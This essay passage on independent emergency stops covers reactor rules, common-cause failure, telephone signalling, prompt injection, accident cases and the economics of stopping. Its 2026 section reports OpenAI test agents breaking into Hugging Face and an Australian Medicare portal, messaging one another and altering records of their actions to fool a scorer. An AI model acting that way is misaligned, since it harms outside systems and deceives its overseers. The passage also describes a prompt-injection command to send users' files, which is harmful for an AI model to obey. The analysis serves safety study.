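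Suppose a reactor has four sensors, one of them shared with the control computer, and shuts down when two read high. If the shared sensor fails, three are left. Criterion 21 requires that no single failure defeat the protection system, so the reactor must still shut down if another sensor fails. It does, because the remaining two both read high. If the reactor had started with three sensors, only one would have been left, and the reactor would have kept running. Criterion 24 thus lets the designer share a sensor but requires an extra one.

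The neighbouring criteria cover much of the rest of the case for a separate stop. Engineers must be able to test each channel of the protection system on its own while the reactor is running. If the system loses power or is disconnected, it must fail into a safe state or one that the designer has shown to be acceptable. It must also start automatically, without anyone having to notice the danger or decide to act. This is protection without human final control, although operators have their own means of shutting the reactor down. There must also be equipment outside the control room that can shut it down.

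In its guidance on reactors and other facilities that don't generate power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes the view that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk without keeping the means of shutdown separate from the control system. A small research reactor can do much less damage than a power station, so there is less reason to pay for a separate system.

The rules for power reactors are also becoming more flexible. In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting applicants justify departures from the General Design Criteria within a licence application, without requesting a separate exemption (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Its chairman hoped for a final version around the end of the year. Applicants can already choose an alternative called Part 53, which the NRC affirmed in March 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). Under Part 53,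 designers define their own criteria for each safety feature and show by analysis that the plant is safe enough (eCFR, *Design and Analysis Requirements*). They must still provide at least two independent layers of defence, so that the plant does not rely entirely on any one layer, "no matter how robust" (definition from Lexaris).

Relying on analysis instead of a fixed rule about separation is reasonable if the analysis is good, because a fixed rule will sometimes force a designer to spend money on a danger that hardly exists. But the analysis depends on probabilities, and the probability that two safeguards will fail together is among the hardest to estimate.

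Chemical plants and refineries have moved further towards sharing. Their standard is IEC 61511, and the first part of the version on sale in February 2026 dates from 2016, with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). It covers the "safety instrumented system", the sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a safe state when the ordinary controls have failed to. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) describes the aim as a system that people can confidently entrust with this job. The designer must keep the ordinary control system separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless the control system meets the same standard.

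According to the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, older safety systems typically had an air gap, meaning no connection at all to the ordinary controls. In the integrated systems now increasingly common, the safety system and the controls share a network, and engineers sometimes program both from one workstation. In a few plants, both run in the same controller. Even then, the safety functions keep their own inputs and outputs, and some designs give them a separate processor of a different type. All of these arrangements can be certified.

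Each step towards sharing weakens the case for safety in a different way. A shared network need not matter much if the safety system works without it. A shared workstation can rewrite both the control and safety programs, so an intruder who controls it may be able to cause the danger and disable the shutdown. A designer who thinks only about random faults could easily miss this, because the workstation does nothing in normal operation and a fault in it will probably not stop a valve from closing.

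### Two safeguards and one cause

The usual way to make a stop more reliable is to add a second one. Suppose that each of two channels fails once in every 1,000 times that someone needs it. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same occasion is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. This looks like a remarkable bargain, since the second channel costs about as much as the first and makes the whole arrangement a thousand times more reliable.

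The bargain depends on the word "independent". A *common-cause failure* is a single event that disables two safeguards which people had counted as independent. A fire might burn through both cables. The same technician might have wired both relays wrongly on the same morning. Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures are of this kind, and that each of these takes out both channels. Write *p* for the chance that a channel fails and *β* for the share of failures with a common cause. The chance that both fail is then roughly

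*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051,

or about 5 in 100,000. This is some fifty times worse than one in a million, although 95% of the failures are still independent. Almost all of the total comes from the first term.

A third channel would hardly help if the same events disable it too. It would make the already small chance of all the channels failing independently even smaller, but the common-cause term would stay at 5 in 100,000. To bring that term down to one in a million, the designer would have to reduce *β* to 0.1%, so that only one failure in a thousand had a shared cause. The 5% is only an illustration, but the true figure would have to be very low before multiplying the channels' failure probabilities gave the right answer.

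Testing won't reveal the true figure either. To be 95% confident that a device fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, an engineer needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure, which is possible for a switch. For a limit of one in a million, she needs about three million. So anyone who claims that a pair of safeguards fails together once in a million times has almost certainly multiplied their separate failure rates and assumed that the failures are independent.

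The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission traces concern about failures with a common cause to early 1969. The General Design Criteria for reactors count several failures with one cause as a single failure, so a designer cannot treat two failures caused by one fire as two unlikely accidents. But the introduction to the criteria lists simultaneous, non-random failures of duplicate equipment among the matters still to be settled.

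Software makes the problem worse, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. If an unusual reading makes one copy fail, it will make the other fail at the same time, so *β* is close to 1 for failures of this kind. The American nuclear industry's trade body accepts that moving from analogue to digital equipment can introduce common-cause failures, but argues that it can also make individual systems more reliable (NEI, 2021). Even if a digital channel had half the failure rate of the relay it replaced, a pair of digital channels might still be less reliable than a pair of relays.

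The usual remedy is diversity, which means building the safeguards on different principles. Criterion 26 requires two independent ways of controlling the nuclear reaction, only one of which has to use control rods. An applicant who wants digital protection may have to add a backup that would survive an error in the main software. The next edition of IEC 61508 will probably be stricter about this too, because IEC's draft of its second part adds requirements on common-cause failures. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

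All of this assumes that failures are accidental. If an intruder or a program is actively trying to keep a machine running, the 5% figure no longer applies, because whatever disables one channel will also try to disable the other. Two software stops on the same network might then be little safer than one. Physically isolating one of them helps more than adding a third.

### Commands that travel with the content

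A stop command can also fail because it travels along the same path as the material the machine handles. The American long-distance telephone network had this weakness for decades. Exchanges marked a line as idle by playing a 2,600-hertz tone on it, and they sent the number to be dialled as combinations of other tones. The line was designed for speech, so all these tones were within the range of sounds a caller could send.

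A caller who played 2,600 hertz into the handset could therefore make the distant exchange release the call, as though he had hung up. When the tone ended, the exchange was ready for a new number, which he could supply with a small tone generator known as a blue box. People used this method to make free long-distance calls, and a few could whistle the first tone. The exchange responded to the tones as its designers intended, but they had assumed that only telephone equipment would produce them.

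Telephone companies could look for suspicious tones and prosecute the callers, but the lasting remedy was to stop sending commands over the same line as the call. In 1976 AT&T began to send them between exchanges over separate data links. Whistling into a line that used the new system had no effect, because the equipment at the other end no longer checked that line for commands. This kept callers out, but many more companies later gained access to the signalling network, and people who got into it found that they could track phones and intercept messages.

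Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, also receive commands and content on the same path. A model takes in a single sequence of text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and any e-mail or web page the model retrieves. If a web page contains a command to ignore the model's instructions and send the user's files to a stranger, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

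Developers mark the source of each piece of text and train their models to give some sources priority over others. This helps, but the marks are part of the same sequence as the text, and the priority is a tendency the model has learned. Even logical separation is stronger, because a software rule blocks the forbidden action instead of just making it less likely.

The telephone companies' remedy of moving commands to a separate channel is hard to copy in full. An exchange never needed to understand what callers were saying, so nothing was lost by the move. But a language model is useful partly because it can take instructions from what it reads, as when someone asks it to follow the directions in an e-mail.

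Stopping is an easier case because "stop" means the same thing every time and needs no interpretation, so there is no good reason to send the command through the model. If a user types "stop" in the conversation, the model has to pick out the word and respond correctly, much as a program on the Model 30 had to respond to the Interrupt key. A stop button in the software that runs the model can end the run without adding a word to the text the model processes. This is logical separation, and it could still fail if the model can change that software. Cutting the computer's power, or using a switch built into its chips, would be harder for the model to interfere with.

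### What a separate channel costs

A separate stop has less information than the computer. A plant's control computer may use thousands of readings, and could detect that a tank is filling faster than it should at the pumps' current flow rate. A float switch responds only when the liquid reaches it. The designer could connect the switch to the computer's readings, but then a fault in the computer could make the switch malfunction too.

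As a compromise, the designer can let the computer trigger the separate stop but not block or cancel it. The stop can then use the computer's readings but still works from its own sensor if those readings are wrong. The worst a faulty computer can do is shut the plant down unnecessarily.

Shutting down for nothing is expensive, though, and sometimes dangerous. A fail-safe circuit stops the machine whenever a wire works loose, and each extra channel is another source of false stops. Suppose that a channel misses one real emergency in 1,000 and also causes a false stop on one day in 1,000. If all failures are independent, the common arrangements compare roughly as follows:

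| Arrangement | Misses a real emergency | Causes a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |
| Two channels, either of which can stop the machine | 1 in a million | 2 days in 1,000 |
| Three channels, two of which must agree | 3 in a million | 3 days in a million |

Having three channels vote on whether to stop the machine prevents most false stops and reduces safety very little. But the voting needs extra logic, which can also fail, and a common-cause failure would still disable all three channels.

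Separate channels also need separate maintenance. People tend to notice when the control computer breaks because it is in use all day, but a stop that nobody has used for five years may have been broken for four of them. If a channel develops hidden faults at a rate of *λ* a year and an engineer tests it every *T* years, the average chance that it is broken when someone needs it is about *λT*/2. With one fault every 500 years and a test every year, this chance is 0.001, the figure used above. With a test only every ten years, it rises to 0.01.

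False stops and tests both interrupt work, so the people who run a machine have a reason to resent its safeguards. An operator who loses an hour's production to a loose wire three times in one week may bypass the stop by fitting a piece of wire across its contacts. This disables the stop even though the computer still cannot interfere with it.

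## What accidents show about separate and shared safeguards

If somebody bypasses a stop with a piece of wire, the plant's drawings still show it as sound. Engineers have learned much of what they know about the gap between drawings and real equipment from accidents and near misses. People trusted the safeguards on a radiation machine, a nuclear reactor, a petrochemical plant and a rocket, but something went wrong at a different point in each.

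### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine for cancer patients, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, three of whom died of the effects. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account, pieced together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' memos. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, so some of the story is missing.

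The machine had two modes. It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray mode needed an electron current about 100 times stronger, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The main danger was that the strong current would come on without the target and filter in place.

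The Therac-6 and Therac-20 began as designs that worked without a computer. When their makers added one, they kept the existing *interlocks*, devices that physically prevent an action unless a safety condition holds. AECL designed the later Therac-25 around its computer and replaced many of these interlocks with software checks, so the program that set up the beam also checked whether it was set up correctly. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them, and estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

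In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly went back to correct it. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could miss a correction made during that time. It apparently moved the turntable to the position for electrons but left the beam at the strength for X-rays. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second.

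The machine stopped itself after about 0.3 seconds. It then displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a reading of 6 units of radiation, although the operator had requested 202. The reading was low because the beam had overwhelmed the detectors. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Her video display of the treatment room was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient died five months later.

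Leveson and Turner report no fault in the emergency switches shown in their drawing of a typical Therac-25 installation. But nobody could have reached a switch within 0.3 seconds, and the operator had no reason to reach for one afterwards, because her information about the dose came from the machine.

Most of the Therac-25's important safety checks were parts of one program, which ran on one processor, and they exchanged values through shared memory. The operator testified that her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

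An overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 shows how fragile the software check was. While the operator was setting up a treatment, the program repeatedly added 1 to a stored number, and it checked the turntable only if that number was not zero. The number was stored in a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command when the number was zero. The beam came on with neither the target nor the filter in place, and the patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

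AECL had been warned more than a year earlier. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant hired by the clinic recommended a device that would check the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November, but AECL did not install it. The company suspected a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and it modified the switches and the software. It then claimed that the hazard had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000.

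This claim also did some harm. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the hospital's staff investigated her heating pad as a possible cause. Their physicist later wrote that, because of the improvement AECL had claimed, they had not believed she had received an overdose. A safeguard that exists mainly on paper can be worse than none if people trust it and stop looking for faults.

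The device recommended at Hamilton might not have prevented all the later accidents, because hardware has to check the right thing. It would probably have prevented the second accident at Yakima, where the turntable was in the wrong place. At Tyler, though, the turntable seems to have been where the operator wanted it, and the fault was in the strength of the beam, so a check on position alone might have found nothing wrong.

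In July 1987 AECL set out its final repairs, which covered both dangers. They included the independent position sensor and a separate circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the software did. AECL also added a foot switch that the operator had to hold down while certain parts of the machine moved. This is a kind of *dead man's switch*, which stops a machine unless a person keeps signalling that it may run. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) admitted that nobody could be sure they had found every software error. He was confident that the remaining errors would not be catastrophic because of the added safety features, in hardware as well as software.

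A hardware safeguard is not always separate from the software it backs up. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective article written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. The parts list for such a machine would include an interlock, but the interlock would work only when the software worked.

### Salem and the two ways to open a breaker

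The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had a reactor shutdown system separate from its ordinary controls, as US rules require. The system still failed twice within four days in February 1983.

Electricity held the reactor's control rods out of the core. The current passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would cut it, and the rods would drop in under gravity and stop the nuclear reaction. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), each breaker had two devices that could open it. An undervoltage attachment held a latch in place while it received voltage. If the voltage was lost, the latch was supposed to release a lever that lifted the breaker's trip bar, opening the breaker. A shunt attachment opened the breaker when it received current.

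The automatic system used only the undervoltage attachment, the fail-safe choice, which protected against a broken wire but not a sticking latch. On 25 February the water in a steam generator fell too low, the automatic system removed the voltage, and the latches in both breakers stuck.

Operators stopped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later by one NRC account, or about 30 according to the *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*. Their command reached the same breakers but operated the shunt attachments as well:

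| Part of the path | Automatic trip | Manual trip |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the danger | Sensors and protection logic | Operators |
| Undervoltage attachment | Used | Used |
| Shunt attachment | Not used | Used |
| Breaker itself | Used | Used |

The manual trip worked because of the one mechanical part it did not share with the automatic trip. The NRC did not require this part to meet the standard for safety equipment, and the plant's safety analysis did not rely on it. If the contacts in both breakers had welded shut, neither trip would have worked.

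In a letter to Senator Joseph Biden that June, the NRC explained that someone could also have cut the supply at the motor-generators that fed the rods, in a room two floors below, about a minute away. Operators could cut power to the motor-generators from the control room too, but the plant's emergency procedure did not include this step until after the accident, so an operator following the procedure under pressure would have been unlikely to use it.

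The reactor was running at only 12% of full power, so there was little danger. The NRC estimated that if the reactor had been at full power and the steam generators had completely lost their main water supply, operators would have had about a minute and a half to stop the reactor before the pressure reached a level that might deform valves needed for emergency cooling. Someone who took 25 seconds to notice the failure and a minute to walk downstairs would have had about five seconds left. This is close to the worst case, however. If the operators had shut down the turbine within 30 seconds, as the procedure required, the NRC expected little or no damage to the fuel even if nobody managed to stop the reactor.

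### A command that had no effect

The automatic trip had already failed on 22 February, and nobody had noticed. During other electrical trouble at the plant, a supervisor had ordered a manual trip just as the automatic system called for one, and the manual command came 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal. Staff later saw both signals and the shutdown on the computer's printout. They checked the order of events but not the intervals, so they missed that the breakers had responded only to the manual command. They restarted the reactor the next day with both undervoltage attachments still faulty.

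The staff had good evidence that the system had sent the command and that the reactor had stopped. They inferred that the first had caused the second, which is natural, and happened to be false. Their mistake also made the two failures far from independent. The Reactor Safety Study, a federal assessment of accident risks, had estimated that a reactor of this type would fail to stop about 3.6 times in 100,000 demands. Two independent failures in a row would then have a probability of roughly one in a billion. But a latch that has stuck once, and that nobody has repaired, is quite likely to stick again. (The estimate is not quite comparable, because the manual trip worked both times.)

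The staff might also have learned from earlier events. On Salem's second reactor, one breaker failed during a test in August 1982, and one failed during a real shutdown in January 1983. Each time, the other breaker could still shut down the reactor. After the January failure, workers cleaned and lubricated the attachments on the first reactor, supervised by a representative of Westinghouse, the manufacturer. Both of that reactor's breakers worked properly on 20 February, but both failed two days later.

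A successful test therefore did not show how close a breaker was to failing, since one that barely opened would still pass. Westinghouse said that lifting the trip bar on a newly made breaker should take no more than 31 ounces of force. When consultants measured six breakers at Salem that March, one needed 38 ounces. Friction had also reduced the force that a worn attachment could supply, and Westinghouse had never set a minimum for that force. Measuring both forces regularly could have shown the margin between them shrinking before it disappeared.

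More frequent testing would not have fully solved the problem. The NRC thought the most probable cause was wear from frequent operation, made worse by a lack of lubrication and maintenance. The breakers had had no programme of preventive maintenance since their installation. Every test wears a mechanical stop slightly, so the operator has to replace parts as well as test them. Before the restart, the manufacturer tested each new attachment 25 times, and the plant's owner tested it ten more times on its breaker. The owner also agreed to bench-test one breaker for 2,000 operations.

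The NRC proposed a fine of $850,000. In its *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), it told plants of this kind to make the automatic signal also operate the shunt attachment. It also asked for regular breaker maintenance, tests after repairs, and a review after each unplanned shutdown to confirm that the safety equipment had responded correctly.

Connecting the shunt attachment gave the automatic system a second way to open each breaker, which would have prevented both failures at Salem. This improved overall protection, but the automatic and manual trips now relied on the same two attachments. The manual trip was therefore a less independent backup, and anyone calculating the risk would have to allow for that. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, was not convinced that the agency had found and resolved the underlying causes, and pointed to management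 failures that the documents supporting the restart had left out.

### Separate controllers on a connected network

Safeguards are exposed to deliberate attack as well as wear. In 2017 intruders attacked the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers were separate devices meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the Triton malware to a Russian government research institute.

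The safety controllers ran on separate processors from the ordinary controls, but they were connected to the plant's other networks. The intruders started on the business computers, moved to the network that ran the plant's equipment, and then reached the safety system. The Triton malware gave them control of the devices meant to protect the plant from the kind of accident an intruder might cause.

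No such accident happened, because Triton contained mistakes. They caused an anomaly that several of the controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into its safe state. The investigation of the shutdown exposed the intruders. The fail-safe design deserves some of the credit, but a design that protects people only when the attacker's software is faulty is not very reassuring. If the intruders had made no mistakes, the controllers might have appeared to work normally until somebody needed them.

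If the ordinary control computer had crashed, the controllers could still have shut the plant down, and this was the kind of event that designers had mostly worried about. But the same intruder could reach both systems. Calling a safeguard "independent" is therefore incomplete without saying which events it is independent of, and connecting a cable can expose a plant to a new kind of event.

The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, released a version of the controller in June 2018 that corrected the weakness, and it made later models more secure. In 2022 the FBI warned that older versions were still in use. It advised plants to always put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, and keep the computers that program them off all other networks. If other systems needed data from the safety system, it recommended a gateway that carries information in only one direction,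 so that people elsewhere in the plant can see what the safety system is doing but can't send it anything.

Even this does not completely isolate a network, because somebody will occasionally need to bring in a new program on a disc or a USB drive. This is also a connection, although a network diagram is unlikely to show it. The FBI advised scanning discs and drives before use.

### Starship and the last step

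SpaceX launched its Starship rocket on its first full test flight on 20 April 2023, with nobody on board. A rocket in flight has no safe state to return to, so if it leaves its planned path, the usual safeguard is to destroy it before it can reach people. On Starship, an automatic system did this by firing explosive charges, without waiting for a person's decision.

The rocket lost several engines, lost height and began to tumble. According to SpaceX, the system then issued the destruct command and the charges fired as expected, but the vehicle took longer to break up than the company had intended. Nobody was hurt.

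Nothing in this account suggests that another computer on the rocket interfered with the command. The failure came after the control channel had carried the command. Charges of this kind open the propellant tanks, and the escaping propellant and the forces of flight then cause much of the breakup. The final step in the stop therefore depended on the rocket's strength and the conditions around it, which separate wiring could not change.

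At Salem, the automatic command reached a breaker that did not open. On Starship, the equivalent device operated, but the result still came late. An engineer who checks only that the command arrived would miss both problems, and one who checks that the last device operated would still miss the second. An engineer can be sure the safeguard worked only by confirming that the dangerous process ended soon enough.

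Such evidence is hard to get in advance for a rocket. Engineers can repeatedly test the electronics and detonators and blow open a tank on the ground, but they can't test the destruction of a complete rocket in flight without losing one. After the accident, SpaceX strengthened the destruct system and put it through new qualification tests. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches in the United States, required corrective work before Starship could fly again. Starship's next flight was that November.

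### The stops that nobody wrote up

Cases like these are good evidence of how separation fails, because each one reveals a mechanism that designers can look for elsewhere. They are almost no evidence of how often it fails, because people rarely write about safeguards that worked. If a million emergency stops worked last year and four did not, a person who learned about emergency stops from accident reports would hear only about the four.

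The published record also leaves out failures, so we can't assume that it makes safeguards look worse than they are. After the first known Therac-25 overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the manufacturer and the machine's operators refused to believe that it could have burned the patient. A government study that Leveson and Turner cite found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals. At Salem, the failure on 22 February would probably have stayed hidden if another had not followed three days later. The record of intrusions like Triton leaves out any that nobody has discovered.

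Estimating a failure rate requires counting both how often people needed the stop and how often it failed. The nuclear industry comes closer to this than most because plants record their shutdowns. The NRC assumed about ten demands on the stopping system per reactor per year, and knew of about one warning event, in which the system came close to failing, per 10,000 demands. It still described the uncertainties as substantial and warned that the true rate might vary considerably between plants, depending on factors such as maintenance.

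The same programming error occurred in Therac machines with and without a separate safeguard. The Therac-20 contained the error behind the Tyler overdoses, but it also had independent circuits that monitored the beam. Leveson and Turner report that at a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses and breakers on the Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use it. Some of the students' unusual corrections at the keyboard triggered the error, but the protective circuits kept the beam from coming on.

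The error killed two patients at Tyler on the Therac-25 but injured nobody on the Therac-20. The machines differed in other ways and different people used them, but the contrast is hard to explain unless the separate circuits were much of the reason. Frank Borger, the school's physicist, traced the blown fuses to the software only after he had heard about the Therac-25. Until then, the trips had looked like an electrical nuisance, though they had been happening since the school acquired the machine.

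## Knowing when to stop a machine, and stopping it in time

The protective circuits on the Therac-20 cut the beam long before anyone understood what was wrong with the software. A hand-operated switch can't do that, because somebody first has to notice that the machine needs stopping. Norbert Wiener raised this objection in a chapter on learning machines that he added to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), published in 1961. He wrote that he had often heard that such machines pose no new danger, because people can turn them off when they feel like it. "But can we?" he asked. To turn a machine off effectively, people must know whether the danger point has come, and having built the machine does not guarantee that they will know.

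Wiener thought the checkers program that beat its own programmer proved that people may not see where a machine's actions are leading in time to stop it. If the programmer had seen in time where each move was leading, he would have answered it and might not have lost. The proof is not quite conclusive, since a weak player can see a defeat coming and still find no reply. An off switch would help that player, but not one who sees the danger only when it is too late to avoid losing.

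### Ataxia, a car and a bottle factory

In his 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he can't sense the position of his body, so he can't stand up. Wiener thought this could disable a person as badly as paralysis. People control things by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, and they can't adjust to something they don't perceive. An owner with a working switch likewise can't control a machine if he doesn't know what it is doing.

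His driver, by contrast, has accurate information and working brakes, but may still hit the wall because seeing it and stopping the car takes too long. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 42 metres before touching the pedal.

Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), Wiener often argued that speed is the most basic reason why technology escapes control. The bottle factory fits that reading only loosely, since it can run at an ordinary pace and still ruin its owner because the sales figures reach him so slowly. Wiener wrote that the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very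 different time scales, whichever is faster.

He conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But they may not understand it until it has finished its task, and by then the explanation would help only with the next machine.

### The timing condition

Wiener's examples suggest a condition that any stop by hand has to meet. Start the clock when the machine begins to go wrong. Then

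*time to detect* + *time to decide* + *time to act* < *time to irreversible harm*.

In the worst case, an operator at Salem would have had about five seconds to decide, and on the Therac-25 no person could have met the condition.

A better switch shortens only the time to act. If an owner takes a week to detect a fault and an hour to decide what to do, replacing a ten-second switch with a one-second switch saves almost no time. Average detection times can also be misleading, because a team that usually detects faults in ten minutes may take six hours on a Sunday night, when the machine is just as likely to fail.

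Many harms have no single deadline but build up over time, so each minute of delay adds to them. Whether a stop comes in time is then a matter of degree, measured by how much of the harm stopping at that moment would still prevent.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault at the firm lasted about 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, investigated and issued an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

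The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A built-in counter was meant to stop this function when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of the program's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, a signal meant for the new software started the old function on that server. The function kept sending orders long after the customers had their shares. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

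Knight could have detected the fault before it did any damage. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the program and described an error. The market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building in one of the firm's accounts, which had a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight held unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. At the average rate at which these positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

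Staff took far longer to decide to stop the program than to detect the problem. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from. Knight's technologists looked for the fault while the program stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which started the old function on those servers too. Similarly, the sorcerer's apprentice breaks an enchanted broom in two to stop it fetching water, and both halves keep fetching it, in the Goethe story that Wiener had retold.

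Knight's staff needed to know the cause to correct the program, but they could have disconnected it without knowing. The SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to do so. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute on average. If the loss built up evenly, which is only a rough assumption, disconnecting the program after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

### Two intrusions in 2026

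At Knight, people at least knew within minutes that something was wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, took days in one case and weeks in another to learn what its own AI agents had done. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools.)

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

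| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents. On-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required. |
| 5 July | Staff find that somebody has taken control of an internal service, and they take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
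| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests. |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then the attack was over. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it. Hugging Face had no means of switching off the agents itself, and OpenAI, which could have done so, didn't know about the attack while it was under way.

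The damage seems to have been limited. According to The Record, Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no sign of tampering with its public models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 700 agents that took part. Some also altered records of their own actions, apparently to fool the test's automatic scorer. A machine may therefore have altered the records that people rely on to decide when to stop it.

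The other intrusion happened in June, when OpenAI had an agent research medical spending and it got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts this at between four and five in the morning on 19 June in Australia, still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it e-mailed an Australian government inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

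OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, though it had read parts of internal program files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the breach. Nobody at OpenAI or in the government was in a position to stop the agent while it was inside the portal, so even a perfect off switch would have made no difference.

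The Hugging Face case is less clear-cut, because OpenAI had information that it did not use. The staff who answered the alert on 27 June learned that agents in the test were leaving messages for one another on an internal service. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what these messages meant. An organisation has not fully detected a problem until someone with the authority to act knows about it and understands it. OpenAI admits that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

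### Why people hesitate

The on-call staff on 27 June had to weigh a certain cost against an uncertain danger. Suppose that stopping a machine costs *C*, and that with probability *p* the machine is about to cause a loss *L*, which the stop would prevent. Carrying on costs *pL* on average, so stopping pays when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

If stopping a machine costs $2 million and would prevent a possible loss of $500 million, it is worth stopping when the chance of that loss is above 0.4%, or one in 250. Someone who is 99% sure that nothing is wrong should still stop the machine, because the remaining 1% is above that threshold.

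This rule is uncomfortable to follow. An operator who stops the machine whenever the danger is exactly one in 250 will stop it about 250 times for each disaster prevented. The stops will cost $500 million in total, the same as the disaster, and 249 of them will look like mistakes.

The operator also has her own costs, which may be nothing like the company's. Let *b* be what she suffers for a needless stop and *d* what she suffers if she lets a disaster happen. Considering only herself, she will stop the machine when *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*, or

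*p* > *b*/(*b* + *d*).

If she would lose her job for either mistake, *b* equals *d* and her threshold is 50%, which is 125 times the company's. If twenty people would share the blame for a disaster but she alone would be blamed for a needless stop, *d* might be only a twentieth of *b*, and her threshold would be about 95%.

Even afterwards, people often don't find out whether a stop was necessary, because a stop that works prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. If Knight had disconnected its program after ten seconds, a manager might have asked why the firm had missed the market's opening over a problem worth a few million dollars.

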